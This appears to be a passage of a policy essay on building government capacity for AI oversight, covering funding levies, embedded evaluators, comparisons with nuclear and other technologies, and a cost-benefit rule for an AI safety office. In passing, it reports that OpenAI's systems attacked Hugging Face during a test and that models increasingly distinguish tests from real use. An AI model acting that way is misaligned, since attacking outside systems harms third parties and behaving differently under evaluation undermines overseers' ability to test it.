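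The Great American AI Act would move CAISSI out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. CAISSI would license private organisations to audit frontier models. Developers would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations.

Some lawmakers have discussed moving CAISSI to another department. The Commerce Department promotes economic growth, which could conflict with safety testing much as the Atomic Energy Commission's two duties conflicted with each other. The Department of Energy has supercomputers and national security experience, but the Genesis Mission began there and uses a computing platform that the department built, so moving CAISSI there might not remove the conflict.

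### Fees and levies

Companies could also pay for their own oversight, as drug companies pay for FDA reviews. CAISSI cannot easily charge for its tests while they are voluntary, since a company could avoid the fee by refusing the test. A levy would avoid this problem, and one set at 0.014 per cent of the four firms' capital spending, or about one dollar in every $7,250, would raise Obernolte's $100 million.

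EU law already requires the largest online platforms to pay a yearly fee for their supervision, capped at 0.05 per cent of their worldwide net income. A platform that makes a loss pays nothing. This rule would work badly for AI because several leading developers have spent more than they earned. A levy on revenue or computing power would be more reliable.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside the leading AI companies. He committed Anthropic to hosting them, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Later in September, six large technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that provides for internal controls and an external auditor. According to ABC News, the administration has not said how it will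 monitor compliance.

Most of the facts about a new model stay inside the company that built it. Evaluators embedded in the company could see failed tests and internal warnings that an office like CAISI might never receive, at little cost to taxpayers. But a company that admits them voluntarily can also limit what they see or ask them to leave. They would be in a stronger position if a law guaranteed their access and someone other than the company chose and paid them.

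### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock make the fullest case for funding public capacity before writing strict rules, a strategy they call "radical optionality". By optionality they mean keeping as many good choices as possible open to a future government. Their argument rests on four premises:

1. There is a real possibility that someone will develop transformative AI within ten years, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
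2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what risks they will bring or how best to manage them.
3. A technology that powerful, with military as well as civilian uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. Building the institutions to provide that oversight takes years, so governments cannot wait until the technology exists.

The second premise counts against writing detailed rules now, because they would probably target the wrong things. The third and fourth count against doing nothing. Governments should therefore hire experts, collect information and learn to test models in the meantime.

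Winter and Bullock do not defend the first premise, and readers who reject it have less reason to accept the rest. To support the third, they point out that even people who think governments overregulated nuclear power stations don't want a free market in nuclear weapons. The history of other technologies supports the fourth well. Congress took more than twenty years to start replacing the technology office it closed in 1995, and even the Atomic Energy Commission's successful training scheme took years to produce a profession.

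Most of the recommended measures would cost companies little. The Biden administration proposed a reporting rule that would have required about five companies to each send the Commerce Department one email every few months, describing their safety tests and how they protected their models from theft. The companies suggested changes but did not object to the basic idea. The government dropped the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

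They also want to protect employees who report serious dangers even when nobody has broken a law. California's SB 53 protects only those whose job is to assess or manage catastrophic risks. They propose subsidising independent testing organisations and setting security standards to stop foreign governments from stealing models. Their top priority is for the government to hire more experts than today's rules require and create a reserve of private specialists it could call on in an emergency.

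The "radical" part is the budget. Winter and Bullock argue that governments should spend almost without limit on such measures, because even a 5 per cent chance of improving the transition to transformative AI would be worth far more than the money. This goes too far. The same reasoning would justify almost any project with a small chance of helping, so a legislature cannot use it to decide which one to fund first. Few people can test frontier models well, so a very large budget might also mostly raise their pay or draw them away from other safety work. The argument does easily justify spending $100 million instead of $10 million.

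In April 2026 they conceded that preparation might stop being enough if serious dangers appeared. In July OpenAI disclosed that its systems had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. Obernolte cited the attack as proof of how urgent CAISSI's work had become. The attack supports the case for capacity, but it also weakens the case for delaying binding rules on how companies test and contain dangerous models.

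### Objections and replies

One worry about building capacity is that regulators with tools will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock reply that elected politicians should supervise the agencies, and that hiring experts or testing models gives an official little power to abuse. They admit that reporting duties could grow into a burden. Their argument is convincing for staff and research but less so for licensing auditors, because an agency that can withdraw a licence can put pressure on the firms that need one.

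Flexibility also weakens democratic control. Winter and Bullock want agencies rather than legislatures to define which models a law covers, because an agency can update a definition faster. Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. But faster rule-making can leave the public less chance to comment, and voters can't remove agency officials. Winter and Bullock accept that governments have to balance flexibility against democratic control, and add that an unprepared government may act far less democratically. In a crisis, it might take over AI development in a secret national project, as some writers predict.

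A government might also use its new capacity to entrench itself or punish its opponents, so the plan leaves out broad emergency powers. The plan's example of this risk is a dispute in which the Department of War appeared to use powers meant for foreign adversaries against Anthropic because of positions the company had taken in a contract negotiation. The plan would require officials to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders, and would favour kinds of capacity that protect citizens without making it easier to threaten them.

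They think an agency's skill at testing models is quite unlikely to lead to harm. CAISI's experience since then makes this harder to accept. The White House removed the centre's director, partly because of his former employer, and stopped its publications, even though the centre has no power over anyone. A government could use secret test results to delay one company's model and approve a rival's. A law requiring the publication of test methods and results, except for details that would help an attacker, would reduce that danger more than White House supervision would.

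Finally, private bodies might govern AI better than the state. Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan in 2025, argues that AI governance should rely on private mechanisms at least as much as on laws. In his scheme and a similar one by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, competing private organisations would set standards for developers and check that they are met. Winter and Bullock like much of this because private bodies can pay more and adapt faster. But both schemes need a competent government office to license the private regulators and remove bad ones. A voluntary group also cannot stop a company from leaving when doing so would earn it billions.

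### The case for waiting

Ball has also argued against strict rules for frontier models at this stage, including California's vetoed SB 1047. He thinks nobody yet knows which uses of AI will do serious harm, so a legislature that acts now has to guess. A new regulator would build those guesses into procedures that are hard to change, and politicians and large companies would compete to control it. If lawmakers wait, they can respond to problems they can describe, and courts can meanwhile handle AI cases under existing law on fraud, negligence and other harms.

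This is a good argument against detailed licensing rules, and Winter and Bullock largely agree with it. It is a weaker argument against funding expertise, because a government that waits without experts may learn little in the meantime. Courts usually act after someone has been hurt, and a victim may be unable to prove negligence if the evidence stays inside the company.

Ball wants governments to stay informed while they wait. In 2024 he and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who is much more worried about catastrophe, called for developers to disclose more about their models' capabilities and safety. The AI Action Plan also called for federal agencies to recruit AI experts and expand model testing. Congress could act on both proposals without deciding whether frontier models will ever need a licence.

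## Which lessons from past technologies hold for AI?

People on all sides of the argument about AI cite earlier technologies, and most can find one that supports their view. According to Issues in Science and Technology, some writers invoke the Manhattan Project to argue for a huge coordinated effort to build AI, while others invoke it to argue for tight control over dangerous information.

### The trouble with famous cases

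The Deepwater Horizon and the Boeing 737 MAX are famous because people died. Governments don't set up commissions of inquiry when an agency prevents a disaster, so a collection of famous cases can mislead by leaving out successes, even if every account is accurate.

Testing whether staff shortages cause disasters requires counting the agencies that had no disaster as well as those that did. Suppose 40 agencies oversee dangerous industries, and 30 of them are short of staff. Over thirty years, six of the 30 short-staffed agencies have a disaster, as do two of the ten well-staffed ones. The rate is one in five in both groups, so staffing made no difference in this example. Yet inquiries into the eight disasters would report a staff shortage in six of them, which looks like strong evidence that shortages cause disasters.

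Disasters also change several things at once. New rules, more inspectors and INPO all followed Three Mile Island, so their effects are hard to separate. The inspection lotteries avoid both problems, but they cover only everyday injuries and pollution.

### Forty-three comparisons with nuclear technology

Hatz searched academic databases, the web and reference lists for works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and reviewed 43 of them. These writers disagree about how similar the two technologies are. They often discuss the IAEA as a model, for example, but most also stress how hard it would be to copy. Hatz concludes that the comparison is still useful in three ways that don't require the technologies to be closely similar.

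Research on past technologies gives scholars ideas about rivalry that they can adapt to AI. One group combined models of arms races and patent races and found that investing in safety can increase risk by encouraging developers to release less mature systems sooner. Joint investment in AI development and governance carries this risk, because money for safety research may partly pay for faster deployment if no rule holds developers back.

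Soviet spies got through the Manhattan Project's security, and the philosopher Toby Ord concludes that AI developers can't count on a long lead over their rivals. If they leave safety research until just before they build a very powerful system, they will have little time to do it, which is a reason to fund it early.

Finally, the comparison makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. The Baruch Plan is a precedent for proposing international control of AI chips, but it failed, so it isn't evidence that such control would work.

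Hatz included only works that made recommendations for AI. A scholar who saw no lessons in nuclear history might well have made none, so the review probably makes the comparison look somewhat more useful than it is. Hatz also reports the more basic problem that there was only one nuclear age, and nobody can rerun it with a different policy. Many of the early studies focused on the 1940s, while more recent ones focus on later treaties and inspections. She suggests that the most relevant comparison may change faster than researchers can study it.

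### Four technologies and their conditions

Vermeer compared AI with nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He chose them mainly because influential people already propose copying parts of their governance for AI, and because they differ from one another. He then asked what AI would have to be like for each governance model to fit.

| If AI turns out to be | The closest model is | It also depends on |
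|---|---|---|
| Very dangerous, expensive to develop and reliant on equipment that governments can monitor | Nuclear technology | Rivals agreeing on the danger |
| Of little danger | The Internet | Private groups that can agree on standards |
| Very dangerous but cheap to develop | Genetic engineering | Researchers agreeing on the risks and trusting a body to write guidelines |

In the third case, a government might be tempted to impose strict controls, but Vermeer uses the example of encryption to warn against them. The United States restricted exports of strong encryption, but determined users abroad got it anyway, and the restrictions slowed its use at home. Engineers built deliberately weakened "export-grade" options into technical standards, and in 2023 researchers were still finding security flaws linked to them. The government was trying to control software and knowledge, which people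 can copy. It did not fail for lack of expertise, since the National Security Agency probably knew more about encryption than anyone else.

Genetic engineering also shows that restraint can fail. The biologists' pause of the 1970s held, but in 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of babies whose genes he had edited, in breach of Chinese rules. A 2023 call to pause work on the largest AI models failed at once, and many of its own signatories ignored it.

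Vermeer's categories depend on where he draws the boundaries. He treats genetic engineering as having no military use, but only because he excludes biological weapons. Frontier AI also fits two rows of his table, because a leading model is very expensive to train but anyone who obtains a finished copy can run it for far less.

### How AI differs

Because private companies pay for most AI research, fees and levies would reach far more of it than grant conditions like NIH's or a set-aside like ELSI's. Private funding also avoids the AEC's conflict of interest, because the government offices that test frontier models do not build them. A government that badly wants its own companies to win may still put similar pressure on its testers.

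AI has no material that inspectors can count as easily as uranium. The best substitute is the advanced chip, which is physical and comes from a concentrated supply chain. Hatz reports one argument that checking an AI treaty could become about as manageable as checking a nuclear one if governments focused on chips and prepared the methods in advance. But chips are harder to detect because they give off no radiation. Anyone can also copy a trained model's weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned, once they are public, and nuclear technology has no equivalent.

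In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that governments can restrict powerful AI for long. They argue that the knowledge needed to build it is already widespread, and that cheaper hardware and better algorithms keep lowering the cost of training. If they are right, chip inspections will become less useful each year. That is a reason to develop inspection methods soon, but also to avoid building a large permanent inspectorate around them.

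Governments have more trouble getting expertise in AI than they did in nuclear power, because many of the people who best understand frontier models work for AI companies rather than a public agency. A public agency will need longer to build a good staff, which is a reason to start early. Restricting powerful models to a few companies could worsen the shortage because, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, only those companies' researchers would have the access needed for safety research. One proposal in Hatz's review would let private auditors check companies' management and security under public supervision, while a public body ran the most important safety tests. This would reserve scarce government experts for the work that most needs independence.

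Because AI is used in nearly every sector, a rule for one sector can easily miss harm in another. This happened with the polygraph, or lie detector. American courts began to reject polygraph evidence in the 1920s, but employers kept using the machine. By 1983 they were giving more than a million tests a year, according to an Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) estimate in Issues in Science and Technology. Congress did not ban most private employers from using it until 1988.

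Existing regulators can prevent some problems with AI, since they know their sectors and often have legal powers. The FDA, for instance, already supervises medical devices that use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor warn against labelling whole sectors as high-risk, because an insurer may use one AI system to decide claims and another only to read scanned forms. But when many products rely on the same model, a flaw in that model affects all of them. Sector regulators therefore need their own AI experts and a central office that tests the underlying models.

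Rapid progress in AI is a stronger argument against writing detailed rules than against hiring staff. Any fixed limit on AI models is likely to need revision much sooner than Britain's 14-day limit on embryo research did. People who can test this year's model can usually learn to test the next one. But they will have to keep learning, because Bengio and colleagues report that models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so tests may miss a dangerous ability.

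Unlike boilers or reactors, AI systems might also do some of the oversight themselves. They could read safety documents, search software for flaws or run thousands of tests overnight, so a small office could check more models. That weakens the case for hiring a very large staff now. But an office that uses a developer's own model to check that developer's next product again depends on the firm it inspects.

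Current AI systems are also better at some of the relevant skills than others. In tests companies published earlier in 2026, models beat people on optimisation problems, where a program can measure success, even when the people had 8 to 40 hours. The same models often failed at complex debugging. An inspector's work includes both kinds of task, but finding a fault nobody has described is closer to debugging.

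### Two views of speed

Governments will have more time to prepare if AI affects society slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor expect its effects to take decades, even if the models improve quickly. Companies first have to turn a new method into a useful product. People then have to learn to use it, and organisations have to change how they work. Factories gained little from electric motors for nearly forty years, until their owners redesigned whole buildings around production lines.

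Safety concerns slow adoption further. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Failures like this make hospitals cautious about the next tool, and Narayanan and Kapoor think such caution will continue wherever mistakes have serious consequences.

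Surveys of AI use can support either side. Bengio and colleagues report that people have adopted AI faster than they adopted personal computers, with at least 700 million using leading systems every week. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such comparisons leave out how much people use the technology, and that computers were expensive to buy. In August 2024 about 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. These figures are more than two years old, and use has grown since.

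The opposite worry is that AI systems will speed up AI research and leave institutions behind. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out when progress could keep accelerating without any more researchers or computing power. Better algorithms produce more capable models, which help researchers find still better algorithms. The acceleration sustains itself if:

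return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

Using a published index of AI capabilities, they estimate the first term at about 1 and the last at about 6.5. The middle term must then be at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index must raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent or so. Their rough estimate of the actual effect is 9 per cent, which gives a product of about 0.6.

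By this estimate, AI progress is not yet accelerating on its own, although it can still be very fast while companies keep adding people and chips. The 9 per cent comes largely from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, so it could easily be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing and do not rule out that it will soon pass the threshold. If it did, an agency that took ten years to build might open with staff trained on models no longer in use.

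Narayanan and Kapoor answer this worry in their 2025 follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They argue that a system cannot remove external obstacles by improving its own design. For example, a hospital will still want a trial, however capable the software is. Cunningham and colleagues partly agree. They note that AI might improve quickly at AI research without becoming much better at other valuable work, and that politics and regulation could slow its use.

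That answer works better for economic effects than for dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that both benefits and risks arise mainly when people deploy AI, but OpenAI's systems attacked Hugging Face during one of OpenAI's own tests. A developer can cause this kind of harm before any hospital or factory adopts the model.

Governments would benefit from having experts even if the slow view is right. The follow-up says AI's social effects are hard to predict and officials will have to react quickly to surprises, such as the popularity of AI companions. Narayanan and Kapoor list technical expertise in government among the policies that would help whichever view is right.

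### When building early pays

A simple rule can show how much these disagreements matter. Building capacity early is worth the money if:

cost < chance it is needed × harm it prevents per year × years of delay avoided

Suppose an AI safety office costs $30 million a year for ten years, or $300 million in total, and there is a 10 per cent chance that a serious danger will appear at the end of that time. If it does, a working office with legal powers would prevent $2 billion of harm a year. Funding the office early avoids the delay of building it after the danger appears.

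If that takes one year, building early is worth 0.1 × $2 billion × 1, or $200 million. That is less than the office costs, so the government should wait. If it takes ten years, building early is worth $2 billion, and the government should start now.

Narayanan and Kapoor would object to the 10 per cent. Car insurers can estimate the chance of a crash from millions of earlier ones, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the cards, but neither method is available for AI catastrophes. Forecasters' estimates often differ by factors of ten or more. The rule is therefore more useful in reverse, to find the lowest chance at which an early start pays for itself:

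break-even chance = cost ÷ (harm prevented per year × years of delay avoided)

| The office | Harm prevented per year | Value of an early start at a 10% chance | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes one year to build | $2 billion | $200 million | 15% |
| Takes ten years to build | $2 billion | $2 billion | 1.5% |
| Takes ten years to build but has no legal power | $100 million | $100 million | 30% |

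People who disagree about whether the chance is 3 or 30 per cent can still agree to set up the office in the middle row and to spend the first money on whatever takes longest. A government can buy computers or hire a testing company within a year, but training specialists and passing a law can take a decade.

The number of years saved by starting early depends on which view of speed is right. On the slow view, there may be plenty of warning. If clear signs appeared five years before the harm, the government could wait for them before starting a one-year project. Starting a ten-year project early would then save only five years, though that would still be worth $1 billion.

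On the fast view, the danger might appear in two years. An office begun today would open only two years sooner than one begun when the danger appeared. At the same 10 per cent chance, that head start is worth $400 million, which is still more than the cost. But the country would have no working office for the first eight years of the danger, so it would also need emergency measures.

The last row of the table assumes that an office without legal power prevents only a twentieth as much harm as one with it, because some firms will follow advice and others will not. NIST, for example, tested nearly 200 facial recognition programs and found large differences in accuracy between groups of people in almost all of them. False matches were a hundred times more common for West African men than for Eastern European men. NIST could publish these results, but police forces remained free to buy the programs.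 In the table's example, adding legal power raises the value of an early start from $100 million to $2 billion without increasing the office's budget.

Legal power can also do damage that the rule leaves out. Suppose the office regulates strictly from the start, and its rules cost firms and their customers $200 million a year. There is a 90 per cent chance that the danger never appears, so the expected waste over ten years is 0.9 × $2 billion, or $1.8 billion. With the $300 million for the office, the total is $2.1 billion, slightly more than the $2 billion benefit. A power to demand test results, or to stop a release in an emergency, would cost firms much less in the years when nothing goes wrong.
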